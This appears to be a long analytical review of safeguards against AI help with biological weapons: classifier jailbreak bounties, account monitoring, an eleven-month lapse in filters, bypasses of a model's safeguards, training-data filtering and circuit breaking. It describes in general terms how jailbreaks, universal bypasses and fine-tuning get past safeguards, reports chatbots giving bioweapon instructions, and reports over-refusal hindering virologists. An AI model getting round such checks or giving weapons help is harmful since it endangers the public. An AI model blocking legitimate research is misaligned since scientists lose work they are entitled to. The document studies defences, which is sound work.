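Sharma and colleagues designed their prototype to put safety far ahead of convenience, and it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's website. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. No attacker got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across all their attempts.

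The earlier version refused nearly half of all requests, which made it useless as a product. Adding a later version, with a longer list of permitted topics and smaller classifiers, raised the share of refused conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The researchers tested it with attacks about chemical weapons, using only those that had worked on a model without refusal training. Refusal training alone stopped 14 per cent of these attacks, and the system with filters stopped 95 per cent. The tests were automated, however, and nobody adapted the attacks to the filter's responses.

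Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions and those answers had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
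| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The design with the probe needs little extra computing because only about 5.5 per cent of traffic goes on to the classifier. The system then combines the two scores, which helps because probes and classifiers tend to miss different attacks. If the older design needs about as much extra computing as Sharma and colleagues measured, this one needs less than 1 per cent extra. Anthropic ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month on real traffic, and it flagged 1 request in 2,000. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the rate of false refusals should be lower.

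There is weaker evidence that the new design is harder to break. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one may be partly luck. The researchers also acknowledge that experts outside their bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, against the system that uses both a small and a large classifier. Finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.

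Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. Two attacks that the researchers examined cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. The researchers worry about this gap because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### Other controls on a closed model

Taken literally, premise 4 is false for closed models, because their providers also control who may use them and watch what those people do.

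Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of worrying biological research. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that in one of these cases, a classifier flagged a request to draft a grant application for a project to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models. Anthropic's responses to the cases included banning accounts and limiting suspicious ones to older, weaker models.

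Another grant application, about the family of viruses that includes smallpox, raised no alarm at first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* attributes its discovery to signs such as the reselling service the request came through. Monitoring accounts thus caught something that monitoring content had missed. Bans do not always keep people out, though, and the people behind the chikungunya request repeatedly tried to come back. Anthropic chose and described these cases itself, and it cannot count the users it failed to notice. It also concedes that vaccine and treatment research often uses the same methods as weapons research, so some of the people it banned may have had legitimate aims.

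Providers can also give vetted users access to sensitive capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such programmes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic's programme gives life scientists several Claude models with more permissive safeguards. Other proposals would give vetted users a separate version of the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to build on pharmaceutical companies' existing procedures for handling dangerous material. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, wants companies to restrict a broader range of biology to approved users.

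None of these controls removes anything from the model's weights, so a weaker version of premise 4 still holds. If a developer has not limited what a closed model learned, only the provider's controls keep users from accessing that knowledge. A single mistake by the provider can disable several of these controls at once.

### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic made a mistake of this kind and disclosed it in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they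 generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged exchanges, so no reviewer saw them.

Vetting was also weak. Outside vendors screened the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have kept out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. It thinks such an attacker could probably have found work with a vendor as a red teamer, someone paid to attack the models.

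Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 were unexplained. That small remainder suggests that nobody exploited the gap on a large scale, although the count depends on how well one model recognises dangerous biology. It is weak evidence of how much the filters matter, because very few contractors would have wanted to build a weapon.

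The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is other mistakes of the same sort. The blogger thinks it quite likely that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers would have gone around them. In another example from the Risk Report, a few contractors obtained a key that let them talk to Mythos Preview, an advanced model, without restrictions. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk to be low. Some outside organisations also test unreleased models with deliberately reduced cyber safeguards, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asks them to commit to a set of practices.

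Tests of a filter's resistance to jailbreaks do not measure this kind of failure. The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts covers only traffic that passes through the filter. Sharma and colleagues saw an early sign of the problem when one attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak for their prototype. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through.

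### Dangerous answers and hindered researchers

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into dangerous answers from ChatGPT. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), it found that hundreds of users had asked how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that the chatbot had given workable answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* is more careful, reporting that some of these users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow. The number of people who asked is not enough to calculate a failure rate, but the safeguards clearly failed for some users who simply asked.

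Company policy may have contributed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that the models should not refuse requests too often, because they did not want to block health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. Digital Trends reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in short conversations.

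The same outlet describes an opposite case, in which Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. Researchers there were trying to use information about a pathogen, and the brief account does not specify whether a filter or the model's own refusals stopped them.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows how a company can end up hindering such people. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Fable 5 model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it released the model with nearly all biology questions blocked. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. After several weeks of rewriting the filter's constitution with more detailed exceptions, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests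 were going to the weaker model.

Most of that improvement benefits people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, including those from a researcher studying hantavirus. A more accurate filter can do little for such researchers, because their questions may be the ones it is meant to stop. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. To tell a drug developer from a poisoner, the provider has to know something about the person asking, which requires vetted access.

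A filter with a low overall refusal rate can still place a heavy burden on specialists. It can refuse just 0.05 per cent of all requests and make a model nearly unusable for virologists, because they account for so little of the traffic.

### Casual and persistent users

A barrier that sometimes fails can still stop most people who encounter it. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, which used attacks that worked on a model without refusal training, at most 5 per cent got through. Someone who tries once, with a jailbreak copied from the internet, will probably fail. The ChatGPT cases show that this depends on where the provider sets the threshold.

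Persistent users have better odds. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is 23 per cent after 5 attempts, 51 per cent after 14 and 95 per cent after 60. Real attempts are not independent, because users can reuse a method that works, and those who repeat a bad one may never succeed. Still, the formula shows why filters work better with bans. If a provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, its owner has roughly a one-in-four chance of success, unless they open another account.

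Building a weapon also usually takes more than one answer. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-step process in which every step requires help from the model. Based on their most successful attacker, they assume a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40 per cent chance of a partial one. They conclude that the filters could reduce the help an attacker gets with a long process by several orders of magnitude.

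That conclusion depends heavily on how useful partial answers are. If they are useless, the chance of completing 20 steps is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If a partial answer is enough half the time, the chance per step rises to 80 per cent and the overall chance to about 1 in 87. The researchers call the model illustrative and acknowledge that it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. It also leaves out other places an attacker could look for a missing answer.

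Filters should therefore work best against novices, who need help at many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. They offer less protection against trained people. As thezvi points out, an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, so a single conversation could make a substantial difference. A state-backed laboratory can also keep trying for months.

### When users run the model themselves

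People who download an open-weight model can leave out the filter and remove the refusals. They also have no account for anyone to monitor or close, and nobody checks their credentials. For these users, premise 4 overstates the protection, because only gaps in the model's knowledge could limit them.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can run filters and ban accounts much as the provider of a closed model can. But the host's customers can move to a less strict host or run the model on their own computers, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

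The provider of a closed model can even withdraw it. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on instructions from the White House, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Anthropic also said other models, including some open-source ones, could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and few details of Amazon's findings were public. But if Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep that capability from anyone able to run one of those open-source models.

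## Removing documents before training

To keep a model from learning dangerous material, developers have to find that material among hundreds of millions of documents and remove it before training. Premise 3(a) is that they cannot find it.

The main public test of this premise is *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 project by EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, some on a full corpus and some on a corpus without documents about one area of biology. The models were otherwise identical, so any large difference should come from the missing documents.

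The researchers used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, known as WMDP-Bio, instead of trying to remove weapon recipes, which would have been risky to collect and test. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virus genetics, the use of viruses to deliver genes, and the history of bioterrorism. Its makers also collected 24,453 scientific papers containing this kind of knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology, which gave EleutherAI labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

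### A word list and a classifier

The first of the filter's two stages uses a word list. The researchers used the language model Llama 3.3 to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the target papers, then used it again to discard terms that seemed irrelevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in the labelled collection. That left 6,178 terms, many of them names of viruses, proteins and laboratory materials. A text search then cleared every document that contained fewer than two of these terms. This was 91.58 per cent of the 410 million documents in the main corpus, which left about 35 million for the second stage.

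The second stage is a classifier, because a word search doesn't distinguish a virology paper from a news story about the same virus. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT, on 198,184 labelled documents. The labelled papers were all written like scientific journal articles, but the same knowledge can appear in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added about 75,000 web documents labelled by Llama. For each piece of a flagged document, the classifier estimates the probability that it contains target knowledge. The system removes the document if any estimate is above 0.0105, so it can remove a document that the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless.

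To work out what this costs, EleutherAI compared the computing for the filter with the computing for one model:

training compute ≈ 8.32 × weights × tokens = 8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

Training usually takes about 6 operations per model parameter per token of text, but it took more here because the researchers saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. Building the two-stage filter and running it on the whole corpus took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 per cent as much as the training, and half of those operations went on generating examples for the classifier. The share should fall for larger models, because the work of filtering depends on the amount of text, while the work of training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. For a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, the filter would add less than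 0.1 per cent.

Counting operations slightly understates the computing resources the filter used. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 graphics processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18 per cent of the roughly 15,600 used to train one model. Measured in operations, the figure is 0.83 per cent. Some of the processors may have been idle during the word search, which runs on ordinary chips. A developer also needs to filter a corpus only once, however many models it trains on the result.

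### What the filters removed

The "strong filter" used only the word list, not the classifier. It removed every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42 per cent of the main corpus and 9.36 per cent of the text for a shorter final stage of training. Half of that final text was web pages, and the rest was academic papers, encyclopaedia articles, and questions with answers. The "weak filter" did the same to the main corpus but added the classifier for the final stage, where it removed 4.96 per cent of the text. The researchers replaced those documents with others that the word list had flagged and the classifier had approved, so that the training text would still contain about as much science.

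A filter's recall is the share of target documents it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it flags that are target documents. On labelled documents set aside for testing, the word list had a recall of 98 per cent. Its precision was 58 per cent on the labelled collections alone and 44 per cent when the test included web documents.

Precision must be much lower on the real corpus, because very few web pages contain the targeted material, whereas more than a third of the documents in the larger test did. EleutherAI did not measure precision on the corpus, because that would have meant labelling a great many documents. But it also made an "extra weak" filter, which removes a document only if the classifier puts the probability that it contains targeted material above 0.5. This filter removed 0.94 per cent of the main corpus. If the classifier is roughly right at that threshold,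 only about one in nine of the documents that the strong filter removed contained targeted material.

Some of the discarded documents suggest the same. The weak filter removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an encyclopaedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. It also removed a set of French translation exercises, one of which concerned drought monitoring. The classifier had reviewed all of these documents. It was trained only on English text, which may explain its trouble with translations.

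This is wasteful, but a developer with plenty of text can tolerate some waste. In its summary of the project, EleutherAI says it was surprised by how little removing nearly a tenth of the data hurt the models. It came to think developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

A filter that works well also produces a large collection of documents on the subject the developer wants to keep out of the model, and that collection needs careful handling. EleutherAI released its models and code but not the documents it had removed.

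### An exam that rewards guessing

Whether the filter caught enough documents depends on what the models know after training, and WMDP-Bio turned out to be a poor test of that. Guessing at random would get 25 per cent of its questions right, while always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, would get 46 per cent.

To test how much such shortcuts could raise a score, EleutherAI gave three other models the answer options without the questions. They scored between 50 and 55 per cent. All three chose the right answer to 405 questions, nearly a third of the exam. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got 73 per cent of those 405 right and 43 per cent of the rest. Its overall score of 53 per cent therefore partly measured its skill at taking exams. The flaw also affects the many other studies of AI safeguards that rely on WMDP-Bio.

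The researchers made two corrected versions of the test. The first drops the 405 guessable questions and keeps the other 868. The second is a fill-in test that presents each question with one answer at a time. The researchers record the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those with the answer "all of the above". The fill-in test still includes questions whose right answer looks right by itself, but a model can no longer compare the options and eliminate the weak ones.

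### What the filtered models lost

The table gives the scores of the unfiltered model and four filtered ones. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on either biology test.

| Filter on main corpus | Filter on final stage | Multiple choice, corrected | Fill-in | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list (strong filter) | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
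| Word list (weak filter) | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models scored close to chance on the fill-in test but above chance on the multiple-choice test. There, the weak-filter model scored 9 points above chance, about half the unfiltered model's 18-point advantage. EleutherAI describes its best filters as bringing WMDP-Bio scores down to near chance, which is true of the fill-in test but somewhat overstates the drop on the multiple-choice test.

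The remaining 9 points could come from knowledge of ordinary biology, which helps a model rule out wrong options, or from shortcuts the researchers did not catch. They could also come from target documents that the filter missed, but then the model would probably have done better on the fill-in test.

The researchers checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had less practice with exams. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after using the word list to remove any on the target subject. Both models gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed the same, which makes it more likely that the filtered model lacked knowledge of the subject than practice with exams.

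The general tests were MMLU, which has questions from 57 school and university subjects, two tests of common sense, and LAMBADA, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. On MMLU, the strong filter lowered the model's score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter made almost no difference. The weak-filter model had a higher average than the unfiltered one, but this is probably noise. Nearly all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, where the unfiltered model scored 47.1 per cent. In a second set of tests in the same paper, it scored 51.9 per cent, and the two averages from that set are only half a point apart. The filters seem to have had little effect on general ability.

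These results count against premise 3(a), though the experiment was easier than the task a company would face. The word list came from the same collection of papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, so the filter should appear especially effective on that test. A test drawn from another source might reveal more remaining knowledge.

The unfiltered model had also learned rather little, because the researchers trained their models only until it passed 50 per cent on the original exam. Llama 3.1, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 72 per cent on the original exam and 46 per cent on the fill-in test. The experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would reduce such a model's scores to chance. A filter that misses 2 per cent of the target documents also lets through more text when the corpus is larger.

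Finally, EleutherAI relied on others' earlier work to decide what to look for. It took performance on WMDP-Bio as its target rather than trying to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge. For another subject, a developer would first have to pay experts to choose the examples. The WMDP collections and exams cost more than $200,000 to make, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains frontier models.

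### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

A developer could also train a model normally and then try to disable unwanted knowledge. EleutherAI compared its filters with circuit breaking, which it considered the best available method of this kind. Circuit breaking adds small sets of extra weights at several layers of a trained model. It trains these weights to keep the model's activations unchanged on harmless text, but to turn them at right angles to their original direction on text about the target subject, so that later layers can't use them. In one variant, the researchers also disturb the activations during this training to bring out hidden knowledge, and train the model to withhold it even then.

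When nobody tampered with the models, the two approaches did about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice scores slightly more, and filtering did slightly better on the fill-in test. Circuit breaking also held up better when the researchers put 16 solved questions before each new one, but filtering held up better against prompts optimised by computer to draw out correct answers.

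The researchers then trained the models further. Even training on ordinary encyclopaedia text, with no dangerous biology, soon undid the circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the target subject. Many organisations fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so one could restore the knowledge in a circuit-broken model without intending to, and might never find out.

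The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on two graphics processors. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. Safeguards from earlier studies had generally failed within several hundred steps, so EleutherAI estimates that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning.

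The filtered models did learn from the papers during the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning they are said to "resist". EleutherAI counts a model as resistant if its score stays below that of the unfiltered model, and reports that its filtered models were still "noticeably worse" at the end. Filtering therefore slowed relearning a great deal in this test but did not prevent it. EleutherAI does not consider 10,000 steps a large number, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. It expects the main obstacle to be finding enough suitable text.

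Later results are more mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared document filtering with a different unlearning method in models of 1.8 billion parameters, and found that the filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text to catch up with an unfiltered one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, from shorter tests on EleutherAI's own models, that filtering may add little or no resistance. But Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining can make relearning over 20 times slower than filtering alone does.

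Developers can combine filtering with circuit breaking. A model that EleutherAI trained with both was more resistant than one with filtering alone to attacks that used solved examples or interfered with its activations.

### Reading the answer in the prompt

A filtered model can still get information about the target subject from its input. To measure the effect, EleutherAI took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were designed so that an expert should know the answer but a layperson should need the abstract to find it. EleutherAI tested the models twice, once with only the questions and once with the matching abstract included.

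The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. Their lack of background knowledge seems to have lowered their scores slightly, but they could still read a passage on the forbidden subject and pick out the right answer. Circuit breaking did help on this open-book test, because it disrupts a model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. After fine-tuning, however, every model did well on the test, including those with both safeguards.

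The test assumes a perfect search, in which the user already has the one abstract that contains the answer. EleutherAI points out that such a user could read the abstract without the model's help. That is fair for a question about a single fact, but less reassuring for work that requires finding and combining many papers. The experiment did not test such work, where a model that reads well could save a novice a lot of time even if it knew nothing about the subject beforehand.

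### Teaching the model false information

EleutherAI also tested whether training a model on false information about a subject would slow its later learning of that subject more than filtering alone. The researchers had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical details but would still look plausible to a layperson. The other replaced the content with jumbled school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the final stage of training for two models whose training data had also gone through the strong filter.

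Combining filtering with training on false documents did not work. The models improved slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice test during fine-tuning, but on the other tests they were no more resistant than models with filtering alone. The false documents often raised the models' scores on the target subject.

The researchers suspect that the documents, despite their wrong facts, helped the models guess right answers by making them more familiar with the vocabulary of biology. If so, even the corrected tests partly measure something other than knowledge. The researchers also suspect that they failed to give the models coherent false beliefs because they had Claude rewrite each paper separately, so the rewritten papers might contradict one another. Anthropic had earlier reported success with a similar technique, so better-planned documents might be more effective.

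### What companies disclose about their own filters

Several large developers say they filter their training data for safety. EleutherAI lists 2025 statements from Google (about its open-weight Gemma 3 models), Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which contain little detail.

An outsider who reads only that a developer "filtered" its data learns almost nothing about what the model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, the extra-weak filter removed less than 1 per cent of the main corpus and the strong filter more than 8 per cent, yet a company could describe either as "filtering for biological risk". It could also say this if it had filtered only web pages and left academic papers alone, even though most of what EleutherAI's filters removed from the final stage came from web pages and a collection of academic papers. The developer of the Beam model gave more detail in 2026, and its account showed that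 the filter had not covered dangerous science.

EleutherAI suggests that companies stay silent because they do not want competitors to learn how they train their models, and because any description of the training data could help people who sue them over copyright. The copyright risk makes companies less likely to become more open voluntarily, since describing what a filter removed also reveals what the company had collected. Academic and non-profit researchers would have fewer reasons for secrecy, but few can afford to train models from scratch. EleutherAI's training runs for this project alone cost $476,000.

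Anthropic published a filtering experiment in August 2025. O'Brien, who led the filtering work at EleutherAI, thought it had reached broadly the same conclusion as EleutherAI's work by different methods. He found these two positive results hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI, and called for more research that outsiders could check.

### Doubts from inside the industry

O'Brien later discussed the question online after an employee of a leading AI company wrote sceptically about filtering. The employee said the company had tried filtering this kind of data and found that this did not give enough assurance against misuse. The employee expected the problem to grow as models rely less on what they have learned and more on tools that let them do their own research.

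This is evidence from someone who has presumably seen larger models than EleutherAI could train, and the open-book test supports the point about tools. But a filter that is "not enough" could still help a good deal. To settle this, O'Brien asked whether the company had used a simple word list or something more careful, and how much useful knowledge it had lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge. He also asked whether it had run the experiment at full scale or extrapolated from smaller ones, and whether it had tested the models with textbook questions or realistic tasks.

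O'Brien also asked whether developers had replaced the documents they removed, because doing so had made a large difference in EleutherAI's own work. There, adding text on general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A company that removed documents without replacing them might have concluded too early that filtering does more harm than good. O'Brien still expected simple filters to struggle when a developer needs to remove a narrow subject precisely.

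Another participant turned the employee's remark into a more general argument. Even if a filter kept all the dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights and left everything else intact, a model with a search tool could still look that knowledge up. To prevent this, the company would have to monitor the model's answers or train it not to look the knowledge up. By this argument, the company does not need the filter if those measures work, and the filter does not help if they fail.

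The argument overlooks that the other measures sometimes fail. For a closed model, a filter on the training data keeps working when a jailbreak succeeds or when someone switches off monitoring by mistake, as happened for eleven months on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A user who gets through would have a model that can search but has no expertise of its own, which is less useful than a model with both. The size of that difference is unknown, and it probably shrinks as search tools improve.

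The argument fails at an earlier step for open-weight models, because it relies on safeguards that users can remove. O'Brien thought people could reasonably disagree about whether filtering is worthwhile for closed models, which have other safeguards, but that the case for it is much stronger once the weights are public.

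## Separating dangerous from useful knowledge

A developer who has found the dangerous documents still has to remove them without losing too much useful knowledge. Premise 3(b) is that nobody can do this, because the two kinds of knowledge are too entangled. In its strongest form, the claim is that a model with no knowledge of weapons would necessarily have no knowledge of biology or chemistry.

*Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Someone designing a vaccine needs to know which parts of a virus the immune system recognises, and so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. No filter can separate the two uses of a single fact, so the developer can only decide whether the model should have it.

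Most of biology, however, is no help to a weapon maker. A paper on photosynthesis is harmless in this respect, even if it shares a journal and much of its vocabulary with dangerous papers. A good enough filter might separate the two kinds of text. Whether the strong claim is true therefore depends on how much useful text a filter removes along with the dangerous text, and on how much worse the model then gets at neighbouring subjects.

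### Recall, precision and rare documents

A filter can have high recall, because it catches nearly every dangerous document, and still have low precision, because most of what it removes is harmless. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, a million of them dangerous, and a filter catches 99 per cent of the dangerous documents but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It removes 990,000 dangerous documents and leaves 10,000. It also removes about 10 million harmless documents, so only about 9 per cent of what it removes is dangerous.

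The developer can change these figures by moving the threshold at which the filter removes a document. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described, and the other two show what it might do at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless documents flagged | Dangerous documents left | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes less | 90% | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 million | 47% |
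| As described | 99% | 1% | 10,000 | 10 million | 9% |
| Removes more | 99.9% | 5% | 1,000 | 50 million | 2% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one removes another 9,000 dangerous documents, but also another 40 million harmless ones. The numbers are invented, but using any filter that makes mistakes involves this kind of trade-off. Precision is low mainly because dangerous documents are rare. If one document in a hundred were dangerous, the filter in the middle row would have a precision of 50 per cent with the same error rates.

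Even with a precision of 9 per cent, the filter removes only 1.1 per cent of the corpus. The subjects of the 10 million harmless documents it removes matter more. A filter for dangerous biology makes most of its mistakes on other biology, whereas hardly anyone would notice the loss if it were spread evenly over every subject. If the corpus had 20 million harmless documents on biology and chemistry, and all the mistakes fell among them, the model would be trained on only half of them.

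The dangerous documents that the filter misses are likely to be the ones least like the examples it was trained on, such as a memoir with two technical pages in the middle. A filter that can only keep or discard whole documents must either leave those two pages in the training data or remove the rest of the memoir with them.

### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried filtering individual tokens, partly because of what happened with GPT-2, an early language model that Radford had worked on. GPT-2 learned some basic French from the few words of it occasionally quoted in its English training documents. A developer who tried to prevent this by removing whole documents would have to throw out a lot of English.

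Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in three medical tests. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and immunology, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or non-medical genetics. This boundary is somewhat arbitrary, as a boundary around weapons knowledge would be.

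The corpus was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A document classifier labelled 18 per cent of the pages as medical, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. About 77 per cent of all pages contained at least one medical token. Document filtering therefore discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text and still left medical phrases scattered through much of the corpus.

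Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word marked. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable topic. They took an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2, had one language model describe each feature, and had another judge which descriptions were medical. This gave them about 600 medical features.

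A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly (four standard deviations above their average). The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that set off at least one medical feature, until no more qualified. This second rule is meant to catch phrases such as "insert the catheter", where all three words should count as medical, not just the last.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used these labels to train a cheaper classifier. Its job requires context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They trained a pair of small models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a probe to the activations of both. They then chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, a measure that balances recall and precision:

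F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The paper's classifier scored 0.894 on web pages, where a perfect score is 1. A classifier built on ModernBERT, a general-purpose model, scored 0.812. The largest single improvement came with the switch to a pair of models that process text in opposite directions.

There were two ways to use the labels, masking and removal. In the invented sentence "The farmer caught brucellosis from his goats, so he sold the herd," masking lets the model read "brucellosis" and use it to predict the words that follow, but training never adjusts the weights to make "brucellosis" itself more predictable. Removal replaces the word with a meaningless placeholder. Masking keeps the sentence coherent but may let the model learn something about the disease from the surrounding words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

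### What the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the full corpus and on each filtered version. To compare them, they calculated the compute slowdown. They took a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

compute slowdown = computing used by the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

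For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The model trained with token removal was about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Both figures were smaller for smaller models, so filtering became more effective as the models grew.

Loss falls slowly as computing increases, so a slowdown of 7,000 can reflect a moderate difference in loss. If loss is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05, a slowdown of 30 means a loss about 19 per cent higher, and a slowdown of 7,000 means a loss about 56 per cent higher. That gap is still large, but it is much smaller than the two orders of magnitude between the slowdowns. The figure of 7,000 also appears to involve some extrapolation. Under the researchers' training rule, computing grows with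 the square of model size, so their largest model used roughly 900 times as much as their smallest. An ordinary model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computing would be smaller than any in that range.

Loss on medical text also makes masking look more effective than it is, because masking works by interfering with that loss. The researchers therefore trained the largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, one from India and one from the United States. Their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not noticeably change.

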